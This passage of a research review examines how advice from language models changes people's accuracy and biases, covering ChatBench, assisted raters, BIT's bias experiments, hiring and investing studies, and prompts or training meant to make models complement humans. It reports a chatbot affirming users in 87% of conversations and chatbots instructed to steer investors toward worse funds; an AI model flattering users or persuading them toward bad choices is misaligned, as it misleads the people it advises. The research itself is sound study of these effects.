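Kong and colleagues then estimated trust and overlap from ChatBench, a dataset of online workers answering multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone and stated their confidence, then read a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers in which the AI chose a single option.

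With advice, workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, an increase far larger than any harm from double-counting in the tables. But workers with GPT-4o's advice were right less often than GPT-4o alone, 85.1% of the time compared with 88.4%. Workers with Llama's advice were right 79.5% of the time and Llama alone 78.7%, a difference that chance could explain.

The ChatBench workers gave the AI just over a quarter of the weight it deserved (a trust of 0.285, 95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). At that level of trust, advice could have made the workers worse only if the overlap was above 0.86. Similarly, in Yaniv (2004), *Receiving Other People's Advice*, people gave their own opinions more weight than a human adviser's.

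The measured overlap was nowhere near that. It was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. By subject, it was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning. This cuts against correlation neglect as the main source of loss in these data, because there was little repeated evidence to neglect. With the paper's estimates of skill, its formulas put the cost of ignoring an overlap this small at less than half a percentage point, compared with more than four points for giving the AI only a quarter of its proper weight. (The formulas assume two options and these questions had four, so these costs are rough.)

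A low overlap doesn't mean that the workers had much to add. Overlap is a share of the *AI's* cues, so it has to be small when the AI has many more cues than the person. In the earlier example of a model with 12 cues, overlap was only 2/12 even though the model had every cue the person had. By the paper's estimates, GPT-4o and Llama had roughly four to five times as much evidence as the workers, so their overlap could be at most about 0.2.

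Kong and colleagues also inferred overlap from how workers revised their answers. This second method gave 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, reversing the order of the two models. They prefer the lower figures from the first method, which come directly from how workers' accuracy and the AI's vary together across questions. The 0.48 is also doubtful because, combined with the paper's skill estimates, it would require a correlation above 1 between the workers' signals and GPT-4o's, which is impossible.

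Workers' awareness of the overlap is harder to estimate than their trust. One method put awareness at 0.32 and the other at 1, the highest possible value. The data rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but can't show whether they noticed a little of it or all of it.

Kong and colleagues simulated how accurate workers would be if they knew better when to trust the AI. When a worker and the AI disagreed, the simulation used whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, this meant following the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the actual workers. Accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone.

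With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong, while the rule used only two numbers. Whether a person should trust an AI more therefore depends on the AI, and the person's own reading of the answer is more useful when the AI is weaker.

The ChatBench result concerns advice that could change an answer, and the calorie experiment concerns advice that supports one, so the same person can show both low trust and unjustified reassurance. A manager may dismiss a chatbot that suggests $90,000 and feel confirmed by one that suggests $70,000, and would then keep the same wrong figure either way.

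### When help makes people's errors more like the model's

ChatBench workers were much less accurate than GPT-4o, so moving towards its answers usually helped them. Shi and colleagues' raters were almost as accurate as the models, and they contributed by being right where the model was wrong. Two forms of AI assistance reduced that contribution.

In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order, without Sonnet's confidence in them, to discourage raters from just following its top answer. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

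| | Sonnet's candidates | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy overall | 62.5% to 61.7% | 62.5% to 64.5% |
| Where the model alone was right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Where the model alone was wrong | 36.7% to 20.6% | 36.2% to 21.8% |
| Error correlation with the model | 0.39 to 0.62 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0% to 72.4% | 76.6% to 71.4% |

Shi and colleagues report the first three rows, and the changes in the last two are calculated from them. Overall accuracy hardly changed because a large loss and a large gain nearly cancelled out. On the questions the model got wrong, raters lost 44% of their correct answers with Sonnet's candidates and 40% with Gemini's subtasks, but they gained correct answers on questions the model would have got right on its own.

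After people saw Sonnet's candidates, their errors resembled Sonnet's about as much as Gemini's errors do (a correlation of 0.60). So a person who has read the model's suggestions is no more independent a check on that model than another model would be. In the earlier example of two judges who are each 80% accurate, a rise in correlation from 0.41 to 0.62 lowers the chance that they are right when they agree from 87% to 84%.

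The loss also appeared on safety questions. Raters judging detailed plans for a household robot rejected 89.7% of the unsafe ones when working alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates, and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks, though their accuracy on safe plans rose.

Showing raters several candidate answers did little to help them find the right one. When the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about which reply a user preferred. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't following it. Either Sonnet's rationales persuaded them or the same features of the wrong answer led both to choose it.

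In the subtasks, raters were mostly reviewing Gemini's work. On questions about cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none empty.

One comparison of two replies shows how this could happen. A user asked whether music could have harmful effects, and both replies made the same four points. The first ended with a question about a film the user had watched, and the second ended with a generic paragraph. The user preferred the first reply, so that was the right answer, and all three unassisted raters chose it, each with 50% confidence. Sonnet's rationale criticised the film question as out of place, and the subtasks Gemini filled in described it as irrelevant. All six assisted raters wrongly chose the second reply, and they were more confident, averaging 67% after Sonnet's help and 75% after Gemini's. None of the raters had seen the earlier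 conversation, which might have explained the film, so the criticism was reasonable given the information the models had.

Higher confidence also affects any rule that chooses between the person and the model by comparing how sure they are. Raters who had used Gemini's subtasks reported more confidence, so such a rule chose their answers more often. Combining their answers with the model's in this way was 0.5 points less accurate than combining unassisted raters' answers with the model's, though the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval -1.7 to 0.6).

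Shi and colleagues call all of these comparisons observational. They collected the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random, so the assisted raters may have differed from the unassisted ones in other ways. But the assisted raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they were adopting its answers. If they had simply been less able or less careful, they should have done worse in both cases.

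Two other features of the study make the size of the effect uncertain. Shi and colleagues sorted questions by the model's separate answers, which sometimes differed from the advice that raters saw. On factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted. With Sonnet's candidates, raters' accuracy on the factual questions fell 26.3 points, so some of the harm there may come from worse advice. Each form of assistance also used only one model, so the study can't separate the effects of method and model.

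## Does model advice reduce people's biases in experiments?

The raters in Shi and colleagues' study moved towards the model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. If people do the same with biased judgements, advice should reduce their bias where the model lacks it, do little where the model is equally biased, and increase it where the model is more biased. People's willingness to follow the advice limits the size of these effects.

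Suppose the manager's salary estimates are $20,000 too low on average, and the manager gives the chatbot's estimates a quarter of the weight, about as much as the ChatBench workers did. The manager's bias shrinks to $15,000 if the chatbot is unbiased, stays at $20,000 if the chatbot has the same bias, and grows to $22,500 if the chatbot's estimates are $30,000 too low. A manager who copies the chatbot ends up with the chatbot's bias.

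### Four biases and one chatbot

The broadest test is *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) by BIT, a British company that applies behavioural science to public policy. In August 2025, BIT randomly assigned 3,793 adults in the UK and the US to four groups and gave them a series of decisions to make. The first group had no help. The second could click to ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice. The third had to consult Gemini before answering. The fourth also had to consult it, but BIT had instructed Gemini to ask questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

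Each decision came in two versions, and the difference between the answers to them measures the bias:

- *Anchoring*: people said whether the number of babies born in the US each day is above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated it. The right answer is about 9,900.
- *Sunk cost*: a club had booked a hotel room for a meeting, and then a library offered a better room for free. The club had already paid either £300 or £30 to the hotel, which it couldn't get back.
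- *Outcome bias*, which is judging a decision by how it happened to turn out: a taxi driver took the route that makes 11% of drivers late instead of one that makes 15% late. The passenger either caught or missed a flight, and people chose a route for the next trip.
- *Decoy effect*: people chose between an online magazine subscription for £43 and a print and online one for £92. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription for £92.

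| Bias | What the number measures | No advice | Had to consult Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Rise in the median estimate with the higher number | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Sunk cost | Extra people who kept the hotel after paying £300 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra people who chose the worse route after a missed flight | 32 points | 10 points |
| Decoy effect | People who gave up the cheap subscription when the decoy was present | 10 points | 30 points |

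The first three results are consistent with the model lacking the bias. Gemini's advice on the meeting room stressed that the library was better regardless of what the club had spent, and most models in Zhang and Ma's study showed the opposite tendency from people on sunk costs.

The anchoring result is weaker evidence about the manager's problem than its size suggests, because Gemini had two advantages that it would not have when a manager asks about a salary. It could probably recall the American birth rate, and models hardly anchor on facts they know. BIT also invited Gemini to mention how the first question might affect answers to the second.

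The decoy result fits the case in which the model's bias is larger. When BIT tried out the chatbot, the model sometimes treated the higher price as a trick to push people towards the cheap subscription. With the decoy present, it correctly explained that the decoy pushes people towards the expensive bundle, but still called that bundle the most logical choice. Without advice, the decoy didn't make more people choose the bundle, which is unusual. BIT also didn't measure Gemini's answers separately, so this is an after-the-fact match with the prediction.

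People had to read an answer to benefit. When Gemini only asked questions, it didn't significantly reduce any of the four biases. When people could choose whether to ask Gemini, anchoring fell to about 9,600, but the reductions in sunk cost and outcome bias weren't significant. BIT then removed the chatbot and asked everyone about a gym membership with a decoy and a cinema ticket they had already paid for. The groups did equally well, so the advice had improved particular answers without teaching people to avoid the bias.

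Many people also dropped out, at rates that differed between groups. In the group without advice, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult Gemini and 65% of those who got the reflective version. People who finished were younger and more likely to have above-average incomes than those who left. In BIT's worst-case calculation, which assumed the missing people were the most extreme ones, some of the results for every bias could shrink a lot or even reverse.

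### Chatbots that supply the frame

BIT's participants read a biased question and then got advice about it, but a chatbot can also be the source of the biased wording. *Status quo bias* is a preference for whichever option people see as the current arrangement. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), a chatbot presented people with decisions and sometimes described one option as the status quo. Describing a particular split of a budget this way raised the share of people choosing it from 14% to 51%, almost exactly the effect found in earlier research without a chatbot. The same kind of wording raised the share choosing a particular job offer from 53% to 70%, a smaller effect than in the original study, and made no difference in an investment choice.

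*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* found framing and status quo effects among 1,648 people who made choices through a chatbot, and stronger effects when the conversation was more complex. So people don't seem to be more careful about wording when it comes from a chatbot. The chatbot didn't suggest what to choose in either of these two studies, so they test exposure to a frame rather than advice.

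Models can also add framing that the original material lacked. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a UC San Diego paper, found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The researchers attribute this to the positive framing in the summaries. Some of the difference could be because the summaries were shorter, so a summary written by a person would have been a better control.

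### Physicians and investors

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a model's advice changes the difference in how physicians treat a white man and a Black woman. They showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The script was the same, but 25 physicians saw a white man and 25 saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about the case, saw GPT-4's advice or asked GPT-4 questions themselves, and could then change their answers.

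Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Physicians were more accurate for the Black woman from the start, although an earlier study with the same videos had led researchers to expect the opposite. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that the bias isn't consistent.

GPT-4 gave similar recommendations whatever the patient's race and gender, so it lacked the physicians' bias. Physicians followed its advice often enough to become much more accurate, but the accuracy gap between those who saw a white man and those who saw a Black woman fell only from 16 points to 15. Those who saw the white man started out less accurate but corrected only about a third of their errors, while those who saw the Black woman corrected nearly half. Unbiased advice won't close a gap if people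 follow it less for the group they judged less accurately to begin with.

With 25 physicians per group and a single case, chance could have produced this pattern or hidden a real change in the gap. Goh and colleagues have stronger evidence that advice improved accuracy, although no group reconsidered its answers without advice. Some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4 receiving a written description of what the heart tracing showed, while the physicians had to interpret the tracing themselves.

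An experiment on investing shows that following advice can remove errors or create them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For any amount invested, one fund paid more than the other however the index moved. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. Other investors first got advice from either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or another participant. The researchers instructed the chatbot, or paid the human adviser, to promote a randomly chosen fund.

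| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot provided by the investor's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, paid to promote the fund | 80% | 49% |

Each of these groups, like the group without advice, had about 300 investors. Investors in the second row knew that the bank could gain from their choice, but this made no significant difference. Correct advice from the first chatbot persuaded about two thirds of the people who would otherwise have chosen badly, and wrong advice persuaded nearly half of those who would have chosen well. So people could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not nearly well enough to protect themselves.

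When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini a neutral question, it picked the better fund in 99% of 1,000 test cases. The bad advice therefore came from their instructions, not from a mistake the model shared with investors. This means the experiment measures how far people follow a chatbot, which the prediction requires and studies of models alone can't measure. Investors followed the advice much more than the ChatBench workers did, possibly because the investors couldn't easily check the answer.

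### Learning a system's bias

Advice can also affect the judgements people later make without it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) followed a bias from people to a machine and back to other people. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of twelve faces, for half a second each, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time.

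Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers. It answered "sad" 65% of the time. A network gains accuracy by using any regularity in its training data, and the regularity matters more when the data are noisy. If the answers were random apart from a slight lean towards "sad", the best strategy would be to answer "sad" every time, which would match 53% of them. When they trained the network on random answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it always answered "sad". When they put the same lean into otherwise correct answers, the network's bias was also 3 points.

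In the last step, 50 new people judged groups of faces, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They learned the network's bias toward "sad". Before they worked with the network, practice had removed their own bias, and they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that group, were "sad" 56.3% of the time overall and 61.4% in the last of six blocks.

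A similar chain made only of people didn't have this effect. People who learned from the first group's answers leaned towards "sad" no more than the first group had, and their answers didn't significantly bias the next group. Participants changed their minds after 33% of disagreements with the network, but only 11% of disagreements with a person. Participants who worked with the network but believed it was a person also became biased, though less so. Both the network's more consistent answers and participants' belief that a machine had given them contributed to the effect.

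The same paper tested the effect of an accurate system. 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. Before seeing an algorithm's estimate, they decided how much weight to give it, which kept them from accepting only answers close to their own. One algorithm was always correct. Another was about 25 points too high on average. The third was correct on average, but its estimates had a spread of 30 points around the truth, and its average miss was as large as the biased algorithm's.

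With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their estimates went from 0.6 points too high on average to 2.7 points too high, while the noisy one caused no significant bias. People again made these estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they had learned from it and weren't copying. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

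In both of these tests, participants were about right on average when they met the system, so they did not clearly share its bias. A third test came closer to a shared bias. It used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Before seeing any pictures, 100 participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time, about twice as often as chance. Participants who then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures chose white men more often afterwards, while those who saw abstract patterns did not. This is the harmful case in the prediction, in which the system has a stronger version of a bias that people already hold.

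Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that people can keep making a system's errors after its advice stops. Their participants judged whether simulated tissue samples showed an invented disease by checking whether dark or light cells were more common. A supposed AI gave the right answer for all samples except those with 40% dark cells, which it always got wrong. People had little difficulty with those samples on their own.

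In the second of three experiments, with 199 people, the group with advice got 35% of these samples wrong, compared with 6% for the group without it. After the advice stopped, the first group still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the second. People who had received advice also tended to apply the AI's mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer.

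In the third experiment, with 197 people, one group had advice first and the other had it second. The group that had advice first got 37% of the difficult samples wrong with it and 33% wrong afterwards without it. The other group got 7% wrong alone and 37% wrong once the advice began, so practicing without the AI did not protect them. About 81% of the participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that an explicit warning reduces the bias people pick up.

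BIT found that the benefits of good advice disappeared once people no longer had the chatbot, while Vicente and Matute found that the harm from bad advice remained. People don't necessarily learn errors more easily than corrections, since Glickman and Sharot's participants also learned from an accurate algorithm. Repetition may explain the difference, because BIT asked people one question about each bias and then gave them a new scenario, while the other two studies repeated the same task dozens of times. A manager who asks a chatbot about every hire is closer to the repeated tasks.

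### Biased recommendations in hiring

Stereotyping is the bias that has been tested most directly. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 Americans screen applicants for 16 jobs, half of them high-status and half low-status. Participants had four minutes per scenario to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Names and memberships of student and community organisations signalled each candidate's race. Forty other people had rated the work histories to check that the four qualified candidates were about equally good.

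Participants then saw recommendations, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers had generated themselves. The moderate versions favoured white candidates as often as three real language models did in a separate simulation, or favoured the other candidates at that same rate. The extreme versions always recommended candidates from the same group. The table shows how likely participants were to choose two white candidates and one other, rather than one white candidate and two others.

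| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Favoured neither group | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured white candidates moderately | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Favoured other candidates moderately | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured other candidates | 9% | 14% |

In the moderate conditions, participants' choices matched the recommendations almost exactly. In some conditions, even people who said the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before the task made participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but no single comparison was statistically significant.

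People who saw no recommendations didn't significantly favour either group, unlike the professors in Moss-Racusin and colleagues' experiment, who offered the woman less pay. The advice therefore created a bias rather than correcting or enlarging one. The candidates were also equally qualified, so the recommendation was the only apparent reason to prefer one, and following it didn't mean hiring someone worse. People might resist a recommendation more when it favours a worse candidate. But employers often choose among several good applicants, and always favouring the same group when applicants are equally qualified is still discrimination.

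Wilson and colleagues cite several earlier studies that disagree on whether people enlarge or reduce a system's bias. One of these, *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), examined how a model's accuracy and its bias each pass to the people who use it.

### Advice that people liked but didn't act on

People can rate advice highly without changing their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants that they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without discussing it. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

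Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 to 1 standard deviations on each measure. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences in donations were statistically significant.

One explanation is that the chatbot adapted to the people it was advising. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly to make the donation decision, it gave away the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. But when it named an amount in conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. A model's bias in a standard test may therefore be a poor predictor of the bias in its advice, because a sycophantic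 model's advice partly reflects the user's own bias.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that advice had no effect. The chatbot group gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, and the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. The statistical evidence in favour of no effect was only weak to moderate. Even if the average didn't change, advice may have led some people to give more and others to give less. There is also no correct amount to donate, so even a clear effect wouldn't show whether advice had made people more or less biased. And people may listen less to advice about their own values than to advice about the fees on a fund, where Greubel and colleagues found large effects.

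### Separating shared bias from over-reliance

When people do worse with advice, they may share the model's bias or trust the model too much. How often they disagree with an AI doesn't show which is the cause. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes a similar point about an experiment that treated agreement with an AI as anchoring. People might start from the AI's answer and adjust it too little, or they might defer to the AI unless they see a clear reason not to. Either would produce the same agreement.

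To separate shared bias from over-reliance, an experiment has to vary the direction of the model's bias while keeping its accuracy constant. Suppose many managers' estimates are $20,000 too low on average, with a spread of $10,000, and researchers randomly assign each manager one of three advisers. All three advisers have a squared error of 500 (in thousands of dollars, squared), and their errors are independent of the noise in the managers' estimates.

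| Adviser | Manager ignores the advice | Manager averages the two | Manager copies the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 too low, spread of $10,000 | 500 | 450 | 500 |
| Right on average, spread of $22,400 | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| $20,000 too high, spread of $10,000 | 500 | 50 | 500 |

Managers who copy the advice do equally badly with all three advisers, because their error depends only on the adviser's accuracy. Managers who average the advice with their own estimate do much worse with the adviser who shares their bias. Researchers would also have to record each manager's estimate before the advice, as Glickman and Sharot did, to see how much weight the manager gave the advice.

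Only two of these experiments vary bias independently of accuracy. In the dot experiment, the biased and noisy algorithms missed by the same amount on average, and in the hiring experiment, every recommended candidate was about equally qualified. In both, the people had no significant bias before the advice, so neither could compare an adviser who shared their bias with one who didn't. BIT's participants started with biases, but all of them got the same model. The other experiments either changed whether the advice was correct or used one adviser throughout. To compare the two kinds of adviser, an experiment could start with people who have a measured bias, such as managers who have all seen the same low offer, and randomly give them advisers who are equally accurate but err in opposite directions.

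## Can a model be made to err differently from its users?

A manager whose estimates run $20,000 too low would gain most from an adviser that errs $20,000 too high. Researchers have tried to get closer to such an adviser by changing a model's instructions, its training, or the way a person consults it. Some of these changes aim to reduce a bias that the model shares with its users, and some aim to reduce the correlation between their errors. Others only keep the user's question from steering the answer.

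### Telling the model to disagree

The simplest remedy is a different prompt. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Yewon Byun and Bryan Wilder tested seven prompts meant to lower the error correlation. They used the two datasets described earlier, in which GPT-5 forecast events and GPT-5-mini predicted the effects found in survey experiments. Two of the prompts needed material that the survey data lacked, which left 12 pairs of prompt and dataset to test. They wanted a correlation below zero because, under their theory, anyone who knows that the model's answers track the truth at least slightly is then guaranteed to benefit.

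Three of the seven new prompts asked the model to identify the human error and adjust its prediction to counter it. A contrarian prompt asked for an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Two asked the model to reason differently from either its own first attempt or a human forecaster's written reasoning. The seventh withheld background that the human forecasters could see. The table shows results for the ordinary prompt and five of the new ones, with squared errors for the survey experiments multiplied by 1,000.

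| Prompt | Forecasts: error correlation | Forecasts: model's squared error | Surveys: error correlation | Surveys: model's squared error | Surveys: person and model combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.216 | 28.5 | 5.10 |
| Estimate and correct the human error | 0.995 | 0.506 | 0.175 | 23.0 | 5.20 |
| Contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | -0.338 | 35.1 | 4.90 |
| Differ from own first reasoning | 0.966 | 0.461 | 0.213 | 18.5 | 5.19 |
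| Differ from a person's reasoning | 0.985 | 0.453 | – | – | – |
| No background | 0.967 | 0.439 | – | – | – |

Only one of the 12 trials, the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments, produced a negative correlation. On those experiments, the human estimates alone had a squared error of 5.24 after a statistical correction. Adding the model's ordinary answers lowered this by 2.7%, and adding the contrarian answers lowered it by 6.5%. On the forecasts, the contrarian prompt roughly halved the correlation, but the combined squared error only fell from 0.154 to 0.153.

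The model's accuracy was a poor guide to how much its answers improved human estimates. When GPT-5-mini had to differ from its first reasoning, its answers were the most accurate of the four sets but barely improved the estimates. The contrarian answers were the least accurate and improved them the most. With 43 experiments and such small gains, this order could easily change in another sample.

A lower correlation also doesn't prove that the model has added any information. Suppose the right salaries have a spread of $20,000 around a typical $80,000, and the manager and the chatbot both typically miss by about $10,000, with an error correlation of 0.5. If someone then tells the chatbot to flip every answer to the other side of $80,000, so that $95,000 becomes $65,000, the correlation drops to about -0.12 and the chatbot's typical miss grows to $41,000. The chatbot has no more information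 than before, and a manager who knew about the flip could undo it.

The contrarian prompt is close to an instruction to flip the forecast, which should make a good forecast worse. Yet GPT-5's squared error fell by half, to 0.216, the only time it did better than answering 50% to every question. The human forecasts on these questions were also unexpectedly bad, so the halved correlation is weak evidence of what a contrarian chatbot would do for the manager.

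### Telling the model to be rational

Other prompts are meant to remove the bias the chatbot shares with the manager. If one worked, averaging the chatbot's estimate with the manager's would cut the manager's bias in half.

In tests by Bini and colleagues, assigning models a role moved their answers slightly in the expected direction. One sentence placed before the psychology questions asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses *expected utility*, the rule of weighing the value of each outcome by its probability. Across the twelve models, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 points on belief questions, where the evidence was weaker. Asking the models to think like ordinary retail investors lowered the rational share on preference questions by 3.9 points.

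More detailed help did no better. On three questions about gambles, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no effect. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human mistakes, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like answers by about 20. Similarly, GPT-4o became more loss-averse after reading research on loss aversion. When the researchers told the large models the formula behind a fluctuating series, the models' forecasts also became more biased, although the same information doesn't change people's forecasts.

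These models date from 2023 and 2024. Leading reasoning models now choose the gamble with the higher average payoff without any such instruction, so on these questions later training has had a much larger effect than the prompt.

### Can a model subtract an error that it can predict?

Models can predict many human biases, which suggests that they could also correct for them. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Stephen Pilli and Vivek Nallur gave models each participant's demographic details and earlier conversation with a chatbot, and asked what that person would choose. Some conversations were deliberately taxing, such as one where people had to compare musicians whose pay and number of shows the chatbot described only relative to one another. The taxing conversations strengthened some of the framing and status quo effects,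 and the same effects grew in the models' predictions. Pilli and Nallur found a similar match for status quo bias in a companion study of 1,100 people, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*.

Predicting a group is easier than correcting one of its members. Suppose 15 people in 100 choose a particular budget split when a chatbot describes it neutrally, and 50 choose it when the chatbot calls it the current arrangement. A model that reproduces these figures has correctly predicted that the wording sways 35 people in 100. But it can't identify which of the 50 they are, and an adviser who talked all 50 out of the split would be wrong about the 15 who would have chosen it anyway. Pilli and Nallur's results for individual decisions were indeed mixed.

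Numerical estimates are more promising, because a constant bias can be corrected by the same amount in every case. If the manager's estimates are $20,000 too low on average and the chatbot predicts that they are $15,000 too low, adding $15,000 to each leaves a bias of $5,000. The correction reduces the bias as long as the predicted bias is in the right direction and less than twice the real one. It doesn't reduce the noise in the manager's estimates.

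Byun and Wilder tried to do this for each question separately with a correction prompt. It gave the model a summary of the human forecasts and told it to estimate how far off they were, then adjust by double that amount. Doubling makes sense if somebody later averages the two forecasts. If people are 10 points too low, a model that starts from their forecast and moves up 20 points ends 10 points too high, and the average is right.

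The attempt to make the model err differently from people didn't work. On the forecasting questions the correlation rose to 0.995, and on the survey experiments it fell only from 0.216 to 0.175, while the combined estimate got slightly worse. One reason may be that the model saw the human forecasts. Both prompts in the table that showed GPT-5 people's predictions or reasoning raised the correlation, much as a manager's guess pulls a chatbot's answer towards it.

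The prompt's wording may also have misled the model. It defined the human error as the truth minus the forecast and asked for an adjustment "in the opposite direction". When people's forecasts are too low, this error is positive, so a model that followed the instruction literally would lower the forecast further. But a two-step version that explicitly told the model to move up when people are too low didn't produce a negative correlation either.

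A more basic difficulty is that a model can't know people's estimates are too low on a particular question without knowing something about the answer, which it could already use in an ordinary forecast. Past cases can reveal a habit such as the manager's low offers, but only if somebody has recorded the estimates and the correct figures. A chatbot that reads a single question doesn't have that record.

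### Training a model for the team's result

Because prompts were unreliable, Byun and Wilder recommend training models to supply what people lack. Wilder had worked on this before language models were in wide use. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) starts from the fact that developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible by itself. A model that can't get everything right should make its mistakes where a person would catch them.

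In one system, the machine either answers a case itself or asks a person, which adds a fixed penalty. During training, records of people's past answers stand in for the person. Training minimizes the team's errors plus the penalties for asking, so a machine mistake on a case it would hand over adds very little to the total. Training therefore mainly improves the machine on the other cases. This directly targets the correlation between the machine's errors and people's errors.

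They tried it on photographs of galaxies and on 127 images of lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer. In the cancer images, 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group that made up only 10% of the images. A network trained for its own accuracy got 29% of that group wrong, while the network trained for the team got all of them right but made more mistakes on another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. The group with most of the pathologists' errors contained only about 13 images, and the total loss fell by only 2%.

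The gains were largest for weak models. On the galaxies, one version of the method cut the total loss by an average of 39% for the simplest networks and 9% for larger ones. On the cancer images, the average gain was 4.5% for the simplest network and close to zero for the largest. A model that can learn nearly everything gains little from neglecting some cases to do better on others. The gains grew when some mistakes counted more than others, for instance when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm.

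The machine decided when to consult the person, so this was a division of labour rather than advice. The method also needs correct answers to train on. A company could collect them on questions like whether a candidate accepted an offer, but not on what salary would have been fair.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, applied the idea to a language model that advises. Their model reads a text, such as a radiologist's report, alongside a recommendation somebody has already made, and names findings the recommendation missed. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small model. Before training it, they had it list the findings in the training texts, then fitted a regression to learn which findings predict the true outcome once the recommendation is known. During training, the model earned a reward in proportion to how much its findings could improve on the recommendation, and nothing for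 findings that weren't in the text. This training lowers the overlap described earlier, because repeating what the recommendation already reflects earns no reward.

### Agreeing with people or correcting them

A model that corrects people has to disagree with them, and they may then stop listening to it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, build on research finding that people judge an AI largely by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure. In their account, confident people keep their own answer, while unsure people follow the AI with a probability equal to the fraction of the time it agreed with them when they were confident.

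Suppose the manager is right 60% of the time when unsure. One chatbot is right on 90% of those cases but agrees with only 60% of the manager's confident answers, so the manager follows it 60% of the time and ends up right on 78% of the unsure cases. A second chatbot is right on 80% of the unsure cases and agrees with 95% of the confident answers, so the manager follows it 95% of the time and ends up right on 79%. The second chatbot is less accurate on the unsure cases but helps slightly more because the manager follows it more often.

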